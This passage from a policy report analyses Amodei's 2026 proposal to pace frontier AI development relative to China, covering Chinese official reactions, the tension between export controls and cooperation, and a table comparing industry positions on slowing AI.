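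The entire difference between ten years and one comes from the estimate of 1.9, which there is reason to doubt. If American labs had been doing research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have been growing quickly, but in May 2026 it was no larger than Amodei had estimated in January 2025. Copying and theft could explain why it hadn't grown. Parrack accepts that a lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or copy methods overnight, and wants labs to use the time they gain to improve their security. The calculation could also fail if China pooled its compute and America did not, or if export controls broke down.

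Parrack's other argument, which depends less on these estimates, is that going as fast as possible leads to accidents that interrupt the work. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might be just as fast overall. This is plausible, though one lab's bad year doesn't establish how often it would happen.

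### Beijing's response

China's government responded to the essay within two days. Asked about it at a press conference on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press).

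*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) instead attributes the official response to the Commerce Ministry, and says the ministry called the essay "further proof" that America wanted technological hegemony. The Associated Press account is more reliable because it names the speaker and the occasion. It also explains how the two ministries could have been confused, since the Commerce Ministry had just rejected a separate American accusation that Chinese developers were distilling American models, and had accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI. Both ministries may have commented on the essay, but only the Foreign Ministry's comment is well documented.

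In an editorial on 13 September, the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI development. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Amodei had made a similar point himself, that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

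Global Times followed this with a report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in which three Chinese experts criticized Amodei. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. A state newspaper chose the experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in China. But the commercial motive they describe is real, and American critics raised it too.

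Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race between developers and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. A leading company gains when its rivals agree to slow down, whatever its reasons for asking. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but did not want the industry to police itself. Amodei's plan did not rely wholly on the industry, since he wanted governments to make other labs accept embedded evaluators.

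### Asking for cooperation while restricting chips

The most serious objection is that the third step conflicts with the chip controls. Xiang Ligang, another expert Global Times quoted, called it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem in comments to the Associated Press, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if America wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to compute.

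For an American planner, chip controls and an agreement with China complement each other because both give the leader more time. The controls lengthen the lead, *L* in the calculation, which allows more slowing if China refuses to cooperate. If China does cooperate, the agreement reduces the rival's speed, so everyone can slow down without the lead shrinking.

The offer looks much worse from Beijing's side. If China slows down while the controls stay in place, it agrees to remain second, whereas continuing preserves its chance of catching up, particularly while American labs are holding back. The usual solution is to offer something in return, such as more chips for a country that lets inspectors verify its slowdown. Amodei suggested in earlier essays that China might eventually share in AI's benefits, but in September he asked for tighter controls without saying what China could do to have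 them relaxed. His plan is coherent as a way to manage without China's cooperation, but it is much weaker as a proposal to China.

Amodei's language may have made agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat. The writer acknowledges that the study did not examine political leaders, and Chinese officials presumably already knew what Amodei thought of them.

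Shultz objected that Amodei had no evidence for implying that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. There was some evidence against that implication, since the Associated Press reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. This is only a statement, but much of the evidence that American labs care about safety also consists of statements.

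Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. He described his position on China as "hawkish". The one agreement he thought the United States and China could probably reach was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Such a ban would be useful, and it would not require either country to slow down.

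### The September summit and the November essay

Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments already planned to discuss the safety risks of frontier AI in mid-September, before Trump received Xi Jinping on 24 September. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use those talks to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share research. Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner, but Amodei was not.

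The White House announced steps toward a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded this and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline is a modest measure that could stop one country from mistaking an accident with the other's AI agents for a deliberate attack, a danger that had become more realistic after July. But it would be used only after something had gone wrong. It doesn't require either side to slow down, admit inspectors or reveal how capable its models are, which may be why they could agree on it so soon.

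In the same essay, Amodei also proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors. One possible limit was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If Chinese labs did not wait, each 90-day delay would shorten the American lead by three months, so a six-month lead would cover only two such delays unless it grew in between.

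He still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On China, he repeated both halves of the September plan despite the objection that they conflict. Washington, he wrote, should seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

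### Race rhetoric with a speed limit

Applying the four questions to the earlier positions and the new ones shows how much came back:

| Statement | Rival | Is a lead an aim? | Cooperation with China | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Other projects | Being at the cutting edge | Not mentioned | Stop if a careful rival is close to AGI first |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | No | "All key actors" must take part | Stop training for six months |
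| OpenAI's plan, May 2023 | None | No | Not mentioned | Possible yearly limit on capability growth |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | No condition reported | Build the means to slow down |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | China | Yes, and a longer one | Sought, with chip controls kept | Slow down, but by no more than the lead |

Only the last column again resembles 2018 or 2023. "Race rhetoric with a speed limit" accurately describes Amodei's position. His limits on the rate of progress are similar to the yearly limit that Altman and his colleagues suggested in May 2023, and his September essay meets this report's test for race rhetoric because he names China as the rival and wants a longer lead over it.

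It is also close to his Senate testimony of July 2023, which tied a national lead to strict safety standards. In between, he and Anthropic said much more about obtaining a lead than about using it. In September he proposed using the lead, although America did not yet have the two years he had once described to Schneider. That was a change in policy, though his view of China stayed the same.

Altman moved further, from telling senators in May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous to endorsing, 16 months later, an essay that called for common limits on AI progress. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, also endorsed the essay, as did Hassabis, who had been warning since early 2025 that a race would make AI harder to keep safe. Their support doesn't establish that any of them agreed with Amodei's limit or his chip controls.

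Amodei's position differs most from OpenAI's charter in this limit. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was meant to prevent a race in the final stage before AGI. Under Amodei's rule, American labs may slow down while they are ahead but must speed up again as China catches up. If China caught up when both countries were close to AGI, his rule would end the slowdown at the stage when OpenAI had most wanted one.
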